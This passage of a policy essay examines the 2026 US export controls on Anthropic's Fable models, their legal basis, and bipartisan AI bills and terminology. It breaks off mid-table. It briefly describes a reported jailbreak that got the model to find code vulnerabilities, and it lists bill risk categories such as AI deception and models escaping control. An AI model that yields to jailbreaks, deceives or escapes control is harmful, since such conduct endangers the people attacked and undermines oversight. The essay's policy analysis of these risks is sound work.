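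Lutnick's letter was less informative. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, says he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the same letter, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Presumably he stated the risk without giving evidence for it.

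According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

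Anthropic didn't claim that its safeguards were perfect. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which gets a little forbidden help in particular circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of abilities. Testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected someone eventually would, and it planned to make such attacks difficult, watch for them and shut them down. It kept customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose.

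The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's deployment, while an administration official told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released it anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since Anthropic had said publicly at launch that some jailbreaks were likely. Another official complained of "recklessness" in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

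The public evidence about the jailbreak's seriousness slightly favours Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought they showed only what "normal defenders would ask AI". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, but this is weaker evidence because they didn't need to have seen Amazon's work to sign. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce office. The government hasn't published that analysis.

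Anthropic brought Fable back with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity work, and in the short term some ordinary coding requests went to an older model, as Fox Business reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The new filters could mean that the original ones were too weak, or only that Anthropic was willing to accept some inconvenience to get its best product back.

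If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, Fable's danger can't be the only reason the government singled it out. The government's best answer is that Anthropic had declined to fix the flaw, and leaving it unfixed does make diversion more likely. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as vindication of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which made Sacks's denial harder to believe.

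### Are the models controlled technology?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. One export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

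Both grounds assume that the EAR cover the models. This is the easiest part of the government's argument, because the EAR cover nearly every kind of software and technology, whether or not anyone calls it dual-use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) considers the weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself.

But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. The law defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, and Mayer Brown's lawyers note that the letter didn't identify the item. The regulations do list "models" as a form that technology can take, but that wording dates to at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

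Rozenshtein suggests that export controls might instead apply to what a model writes. The EAR control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps someone build such a tool might be controlled technology. Giving the answer to a foreigner would then be an export in the ordinary sense. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter didn't mention particular outputs or specify which controlled items they would help to build. The theory also justifies less than Lutnick demanded. It supports blocking dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters can't block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

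### Is answering a prompt a "release"?

It was harder for the government to show that Anthropic had exported anything. When a customer types a question, Anthropic runs the model on its own computers and sends back an answer. The customer never receives the model's weights, design or source code.

Under the EAR, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. It had issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown reports that all three were still on its website in June 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, summarises BIS's position that a company running software on an American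 server doesn't export it by letting foreigners use it, so long as they can't download it and don't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

The government could argue that AI models are different because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, giving them access looks more like a transfer.

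The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat count as a release. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for licensing every conversation.

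In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This suggests that Congress thought BIS lacked that power, though legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has. The rule that BIS issued in November is stronger evidence. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power in third countries, but it works mainly by requiring a licence to ship the chips to the data centre. BIS would hardly need such an indirect method if remote use were already an export. Wiley's lawyers say the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without overturning it.

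The Harvard essay accepts that giving someone direct access to the weights, by contrast, probably is a release. Lutnick's letter therefore had its strongest legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Rozenshtein points out that barring them could have kept some of the people best able to fix the jailbreak from working on it. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos.

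### From military intelligence to every foreigner

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person.

Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of diversion a factual basis. A Chinese intelligence officer could evade a ban on Chinese users alone by opening an account through a front company in Singapore. But the officer could also use a front company in Delaware, which wouldn't count as a foreign person and wouldn't need a licence.

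Earlier "is informed" letters were much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how Commerce has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter Nvidia received named two countries. Both Just Security and Mayer Brown call the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, and the provision it cites doesn't obviously support such a broad control.

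On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that ECRA attaches to emerging technologies. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked for the evidence of military-intelligence use and the criteria by which he would lift the control. Kessler testified a month later that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That answers the question about section 744.22 but not the one about ECRA's emerging-technology power, Lutnick's other source of authority.

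Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Its central claim was that Commerce had exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). ECRA keeps judges from reviewing most of BIS's decisions for reasonableness, so it was sensible to argue instead that BIS had no power to act at all. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left much less for a court to undo.

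On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The later judgement looks right. The government could probably have required a licence to give foreigners a model's weights, but it had a weak case for requiring one to let them ask the model questions.

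Commerce had few better options. The Harvard essay and Mayer Brown's lawyers discuss several:

| Possible authority | What it offered | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The control-list entry for model weights | BIS had already written it | BIS had stopped enforcing it, and it didn't cover access |
| A temporary entry in the 0Y521 category, for items not yet classified | Published criteria that would apply to every developer | It would still have to treat access as an export |
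| Treasury's sanctions under the 1977 emergency-powers law | Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia | Congress has barred that law's use against "informational materials" |
| A 2019 emergency order on information technology | It concerns threats from foreign adversaries | It was designed for imports |

### A voluntary process with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different way of handling such models. It directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government up to 30 days to examine it.

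Reports often describe the window for showing the government a model as 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service says more precisely that the window comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A developer that releases models in stages would therefore have to show the government its model earlier than the common description suggests.

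By its own terms, the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service therefore describes it as stopping short of formal licensing and warns that it will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the definition and the details. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. A developer outside the discussions can't look up whether its next model is covered.

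The Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic letter turned this into licensing in all but name. Its best example is OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

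Kessler's testimony supports this reading more strongly than the critics' arguments do. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS can restrict a model's spread if its developer skips the review, and that the industry now knows this.

"Licensing" seems a fair description of how things worked that summer for the few American companies with the most capable closed models, although the evidence comes from only two companies in one month. A developer that skips the review breaks no law unless it receives a letter, and OpenAI described its restricted release as a short-term step. A formal system would have advantages for the companies, because an ordinary applicant for an export licence gets a published rule and a timetable for the decision. OpenAI got only a request, and Anthropic's shutdown had shown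 what might follow if it refused.

### Should the government have such a power?

Many critics of the letter accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a process set by Congress in law. Amodei had published an essay that month proposing such a process for models that outside assessors judge to present "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress favours a temporary power with judicial review, and concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

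The case for a flexible power rests partly on speed. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws could do damage long before an agency finishes writing a rule, and its provider can switch it off in an evening. A flexible power also avoids relying on technical thresholds that become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Lutnick acted within a day of Jassy's call to Bessent. He lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed its filters and promised earlier access, so the administration can say that the controls worked.

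R Street argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that the government shouldn't be able to shut down an AI company whenever someone finds one. The comparison to other software is only partly convincing, because an ordinary flaw mostly endangers the people who use the software, while a jailbroken model could help its user attack someone else.

The objections to using export-control law in particular are stronger. Export-control law sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. The letter protected people from American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American.

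The law also gave Lutnick few choices between a warning and a worldwide licence requirement. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for remedies proportionate to the problem and a standard process for evaluating models. A regulator with such powers might have ordered Anthropic to disable Fable's security features for a week and left the rest running. Anthropic eventually did something similar on its own.

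Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "least answerable" instrument the government had. Lutnick could act through a private letter to one company, without published criteria and with little fear of the courts. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who, before an election, names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out under an unpublished framework.

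Other critics worry about losing customers abroad. The administration has a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the letter showed the strategy behind that programme was "no longer relevant" to those making decisions (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that strict controls encourage buyers to find or develop alternatives, even inferior ones. Some European lawmakers were already calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. These are predictions, and 18 days is a short time to lose a market. But a foreign hospital or bank that depends on an American model now has a reason to keep a second supplier.

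### Open weights and free speech

None of this has much effect on models whose weights are already public. Published technology generally falls outside the EAR, so BIS can't require a licence to download weights that a developer has lawfully posted for anyone to copy. BIS could try to act before publication by sending an "is informed" letter. It could also write a rule denying weights the exclusion for published material, as Commerce did for encryption software in 1996. Since entry 4E091 was rescinded, the control list has had no entry for the weights of any model, open or closed.

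Export controls weigh much more heavily on companies like Anthropic than on developers that publish their models' weights, even though Anthropic could watch Fable's users, block some of them and withdraw the model. A developer can do none of these things after publishing the weights. The four House members asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained in unrestricted use. If so, shutting down Fable achieved little. Even if not, the shutdown may only have delayed access to those abilities, since NTIA had found in 2024 that open models tend to match the leading closed ones within months or years.

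The Harvard essay suggests that the exclusion for published material might also have helped Anthropic, because Fable was so widely available. That seems doubtful, since the public could use Fable but not copy it, but the argument is stronger as a reply to the government. If every answer released the model's technology, as Commerce's theory required, then Anthropic had been releasing that technology to hundreds of millions of people, which begins to sound like publication. But the exclusion applies only if the owner lets people pass the material on freely, so the reply would depend on Anthropic's terms of service.

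The exclusion exists partly because of the First Amendment, and the encryption cases are the nearest precedents. Bernstein won twice against the licensing rules, but the government relaxed them before a final ruling. Tech Policy Press therefore overstates the outcome when it says the cases settled the government's power to control intangible code.

Those cases also apply poorly to model weights. The court in *Junger* protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and people don't read weights for ideas. A researcher who posts weights so that others can check an experiment has a better claim to protection, but the court also left the government some room to regulate what code does.

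A model's answers look much more like speech. Lutnick's letter would have required Anthropic to get a licence before Fable could summarise a novel for a foreign student in Ohio, which resembles the prior restraint that Bernstein complained about. The government would reply that it was controlling a hacking tool, whatever else the tool could do, much as Clinton's order had controlled encryption because of its function. That argument is stronger for answers about software flaws than for answers about novels.

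In its complaint, Legion made the related argument that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Congress exempted such materials from the 1977 emergency-powers law, but ECRA has no such exemption. The argument would therefore matter most if the government gave up on export controls and tried sanctions instead.

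## Did the framing win support from both parties, and did the word last?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have worked together on several proposals about the dangers listed in the 2023 order. Three of these, from 2024 and 2025, are the best evidence that a focus on security could win support from both parties. All three covered much the same models as the order, but none called them "dual-use".

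### Three joint proposals

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed federal licences for the most advanced AI. Reed's announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the plan as the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks.

Under the plan, a developer would notify a federal body before training a "frontier model", build in safeguards, and get a licence before releasing it. The body could allow open release of a low-risk model and limit a riskier one to vetted customers. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or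 nuclear work. The senators credited the 10^26 figure to Executive Order 14110 but chose a different name for the models above it.

The plan dealt only with misuse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed it but asked the senators to also cover systems that even well-meaning people might fail to control (MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024)).

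In December the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, turned the plan into a Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill kept the compute threshold, copied the order's limits for computing clusters and called the models "covered frontier artificial intelligence models". But it was less strict with companies than the April plan. A new office in the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval, according to Hassan's announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

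The bill's findings cite a September 2023 Senate hearing on the national-security threats of advanced technology. Hassan and Romney led the subcommittee that held the hearing, a month before Biden signed the order. So at least two of the bill's sponsors were working on the problem together before the order applied the term "dual-use" to any model.

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, borrowed much more of the order's text. His bill, the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), would have given BIS clear authority to require licences for exporting a "covered artificial intelligence system", including its weights. The definition of that term in AGORA's copy of the bill repeats the order's three examples of dangerous tasks almost word for word and, like section 3(k), covers models sold with safeguards.

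McCaul's version had no minimum size. It covered help with weapons for "experts or non-experts", so it would have included the government weapons laboratory imagined earlier with MegaSyn, which the order's example left out. That makes sense for an export bill, because a foreign government's weapons designers are experts.

The ENFORCE Act is the best evidence that the framing appealed to both parties. Seven months after the order, McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had reused the core of its definition, and his committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024. But McCaul had dropped the order's name for the category. In the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), he used "dual-use" for the items BIS already controlled, such as advanced chips. He called the AI systems "military-grade",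 apparently because he wanted a stronger word for this audience, and compared AI to the Manhattan Project.

The committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warned that without the bill, BIS could not respond if a company sold a dangerous AI system to China. Two years later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models without such a law, though on doubtful legal grounds.

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal took another approach in the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department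 would also give Congress options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Harms covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney plan and bill, 2024 | Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent (one Democrat joined for the bill) | Chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats; the bill added radiological ones | Introduced, with no vote |
| ENFORCE Act, 2024 | Eight Republicans and four Democrats | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Approved in committee, with no vote by the full House |
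| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | One Republican and one Democrat | Weapons, failures of infrastructure, loss of control, deception by AI, and erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets | Still in committee in June 2026 |

(The ENFORCE Act's sponsors are from LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's status is from LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).)

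The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is some evidence against the theory that politicians needed a narrow security framing to agree. Its duties are stricter than the order's, and the harms it covers include lost jobs and lost liberties. But it had only two sponsors, so it shows little about what most members of either party would accept.

### What the parties voted for together

The Romney bill and the ENFORCE Act covered similar dangers in the same year, and neither named its category "dual-use", so the word can't explain why the ENFORCE Act won a committee vote by a margin of 40 and the Romney bill got no vote. Timing is part of the explanation. The senators introduced the Romney bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a page from a science-policy news service, lists no later action.

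But the two bills also asked for different things. McCaul wanted to limit what China could get, whereas the senators wanted American companies to submit their models for review. Measures of the first kind have done very well in the House:

- In January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain AI chip exports, even though it had a prominent opponent in the White House, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The committee also voted 47–0 for a report on China's AI capabilities.
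- That month the full House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill-tracking page. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee.
- In April 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 for a ten-year limit on bringing cases over export-control violations, and 44–0 for a bill on how agencies settle licensing disputes (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026)).

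The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows how members defended one of these bills. Three Republicans and one Democrat spoke. All four named China, and none said "dual-use". The Democrat, Gabe Amo, supported the Republican bill but accused President Trump of "auctioning off our chips to the highest bidder".

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, echoed the order's list of dangers when he said he didn't want foreign adversaries to use American technology to train AI models for mass-destruction weapons, automated cyberattacks or evading human oversight. An earlier version of the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in the previous Congress, contained this list in nearly the order's words. The version that passed in 2026 left the list out and lets the Commerce Secretary decide when remote use of a controlled item "could pose a serious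 risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Rivalry with China therefore explains these votes better than the term "dual-use" does. The rivalry was already uniting the parties before October 2023, and it still does in debates where nobody uses the order's terminology. McCaul's speech fits the idea that the term made BIS seem the obvious agency for AI, but he could have made the same case by pointing to the chip controls.

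### Republican objections to the order

Calling models "dual-use" does not seem to have reassured Republicans. They objected to the order's reporting duty in particular, even though it dealt with weapons and cyberattacks and rested on a defense statute.

Objections began within weeks. At a House hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent and concerning. She complained that he had used the act's emergency powers for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production (Axios, 2023).

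On 21 March 2024, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, asked about the reporting requirement, "What does this have to do with defense production?" She called that use of the Defense Production Act overreach and "quite frankly, illegal", citing a letter from 20 state attorneys general. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified that the order turned a law meant to encourage production into one for restraining innovation.

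Mace opposed the order on national-security grounds. She considered losing the lead in AI to China the biggest security risk, and thought that forcing companies to share valuable data could drive developers abroad. She also warned that the government's records could become a target list for foreign hackers. That is a reasonable worry about a central store of sensitive information, but she overstated what the order required. According to the R Street Institute's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*, she told the hearing that companies had to hand over "crown jewel secrets" daily. Even the rule BIS later proposed asked only for quarterly reports.

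The senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, defended the order mainly by praising its balance of innovation and equity, its commitment to ethical AI and the private companies' safety promises. Neither he nor Mace, the subcommittee's two leading members, used "dual-use" in an opening statement, so they didn't try to build common ground between the parties on the term there.

The two parties weren't completely opposed. Mace supported the order's plans to hire more AI specialists and buy more AI for the government. Connolly quoted witnesses Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing, including one who had called the order an important step. The parties disagreed mostly about presidential power and regulation, and much less about whether AI could help someone build a weapon.

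In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, but his administration soon resumed testing models for dangerous abilities.

### What outlived the order

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But he told the centre to evaluate AI for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which had been among the institute's main subjects.

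The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, similarly warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national-security risks through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It told CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for such risks, and to look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in Chinese models. The plan added explosives to the order's list of weapons, but its attention to Chinese models was a bigger change, because the 2023 reporting duty had concerned what American companies were building.

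| Part of the Biden policy | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Tests for help with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons | Continued at the renamed centre |
| A federal centre for testing models | Kept, without "safety" in its name |
| Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Ended with the revocation |
| A general compute threshold for reporting | Ended with the revocation, though bills in Congress still use the number |
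| "Dual-use foundation model" as a category of policy | Dropped in favour of "frontier" |

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. That fits the centre's new name and the June 2026 order's focus on cyber abilities. It fits the CBRN work less well. The Trump administration treats AI help with weapons as a security problem, whereas the Biden administration treated it as a safety problem, but the testing changed less than the label.

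Members of both parties have also tried to give the centre a permanent legal basis. In February 2026 Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, planned to reintroduce a bill that would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). In April Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which would establish the centre by law and make it responsible for measuring the "security, and safety" of AI systems, so Republicans could evidently still use the word "safety".

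It is harder to say whether the "dual-use" framing saved the testing. A conservative administration takes weapons and hacking more seriously than algorithmic discrimination, so an institute known mainly for work on weapons and hacking had a better chance of surviving. But it would have had that advantage whatever the work was called. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted the work to continue. During the Biden administration, they had agreed to give government testers access to major new models before and after release.

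### From "dual-use" to "frontier" and "super intelligence"

BIS still used the term "dual-use AI models" in the AI diffusion rule, five days before the revocation. After the revocation, "frontier" largely replaced "dual-use" in policy on advanced models. The Action Plan used "frontier", and Executive Order 14409 adopted "covered frontier model" in June 2026.

This name is almost the same as the one in the Romney bill of 18 months earlier, but the categories differ. The senators defined theirs by training compute and by a model's generality or its intended use in dangerous fields, while Trump's order relies on the classified cyber tests. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall within the senators' category if it was trained with enough compute, but might fall outside Trump's.

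The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models with the technologies in the Wassenaar Arrangement, such as sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military applications. The comparison describes the models well, because the same hacking ability is useful to a bank's security team and to an army, but it describes the policy less well. Wassenaar's list is public, so a laser manufacturer can check whether its product is on it. The list also guides export controls, whereas the order's voluntary review covers releases to American partners too. The idea of dual use survived in this case, but the term and the old method of control did not.

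Congress has moved in the same direction. In July 2026 Obernolte drafted the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the House, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has the text on her website. It defines a "foundation model" much as the Stanford researchers did, and a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order's term "foundation model" is therefore still in use, but without "dual-use" in front of it.

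The act's other main term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
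- a model that escapes the control of its developer or user

These resemble the order's three examples, but the definition is much tighter. The FRONTIER Act puts numbers on "serious risk", which the order left undefined. The act also excludes information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, which is part of the marginal-risk test that NTIA had to add to the order's definition. Loss of control fits easily under "catastrophic risk", though it never suited the label "dual-use".

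Other proposals from 2026 use their own terms. Obernolte's longer draft, summarized in his office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, also uses "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". A June amendment filed with the House Rules Committee refers to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which includes help with CBRN and offensive cyber weapons. The House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also from June, applies to "covered models".

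"Dual-use foundation model" isn't a defined term in the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the Remote Access Security Act. Another of the many AI bills pending in Congress may still use it, perhaps copied from an older draft. But the phrase is no longer the usual name for advanced models, even in bills that cover much the same dangers.

In November 2026 a BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), referred to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", meaning the hardware that officials had previously called AI chips. The rule's title refers only to "advanced semiconductors". The chips don't meet the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence", which is a system that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, act independently for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways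 that escape human control. An agency can use a dramatic term this loosely when the legal duties depend on technical specifications elsewhere.

### What voters think

Members of Congress sometimes cite polls as evidence that these policies appeal to both parties. McCaul told his committee that 64 percent of respondents in an industry poll, "both Democrat and Republican", supported the main provisions of the ENFORCE Act. He didn't name the pollster or give the sample size or the questions, so the figure is hard to interpret.

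Better surveys do find similar levels of concern in the two parties. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fifty percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents were more concerned than excited, as were 51 percent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents. The question covers every kind of worry about AI, from cheating at school to war, so people in the two parties may have had different dangers in mind.

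Gallup asked a question closer to policy that spring, in a survey of 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. People chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible. Among Democrats, 88 percent chose keeping the rules, as did 79 percent of Republicans. This shows broad support for regulation in general, but the question did not mention weapons or dual use. A respondent could favour data-security rules and still oppose making companies report to BIS.

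The parties differ more in how much they trust the regulator. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Some of the earlier Republican hostility to Biden's order may likewise have been more about who was in charge than about the policy.

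None of these questions isolates the effect of the word "dual-use". To measure it, a pollster would have to describe the same reporting duty to randomly chosen groups, changing only what the models are called, and compare the answers by party.

An older experiment tested security messages about AI, but not the term "dual-use". Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, some of whom read a nationalist message about AI before giving their views on military investment and cooperation with China. The message had no detectable effect on their policy preferences. This is a reason to doubt that "dual-use" would have changed many voters' views, but the survey took place four years before ChatGPT and tested ordinary adults rather than the legislators and officials who encountered the term.

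## What did the framing leave out?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, a year before the 2023 order. The *Blueprint* begins with harms unrelated to weapons: medical systems that had proved unsafe or biased, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduced old discrimination, and companies that tracked people through social media without their consent. It sets out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and they shouldn't discriminate. People should control their own data, know when a system is affecting them and why, and be able to reach a human being who can fix mistakes.

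The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights avoids defining AI. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to things like housing, credit and healthcare, so a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants would qualify. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy explained that technical definitions change with the technology and that much simpler tools can do the same harm.

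But the Blueprint's legal disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and not US government policy. Under the disclaimer, the principles also don't limit any lawful national-security or intelligence activity. So a year before anyone in government wrote "dual-use foundation model", consumer harms were covered only by a statement of principles, from which security agencies were already exempt.

### What the order made people do

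The 2023 order cites the Blueprint and has separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements in the order, including 23 on safety standards, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and CBRN threats. Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker lists 20 in the sections on workers and civil rights alone, so the order did not neglect these subjects in its number of requirements.

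The tasks differ much more in how binding they are. This table groups the 20 tasks by the action requested and lists them alongside the main duties aimed at AI and cloud companies.

| Requirement | Number | Force |
|---|---|---|
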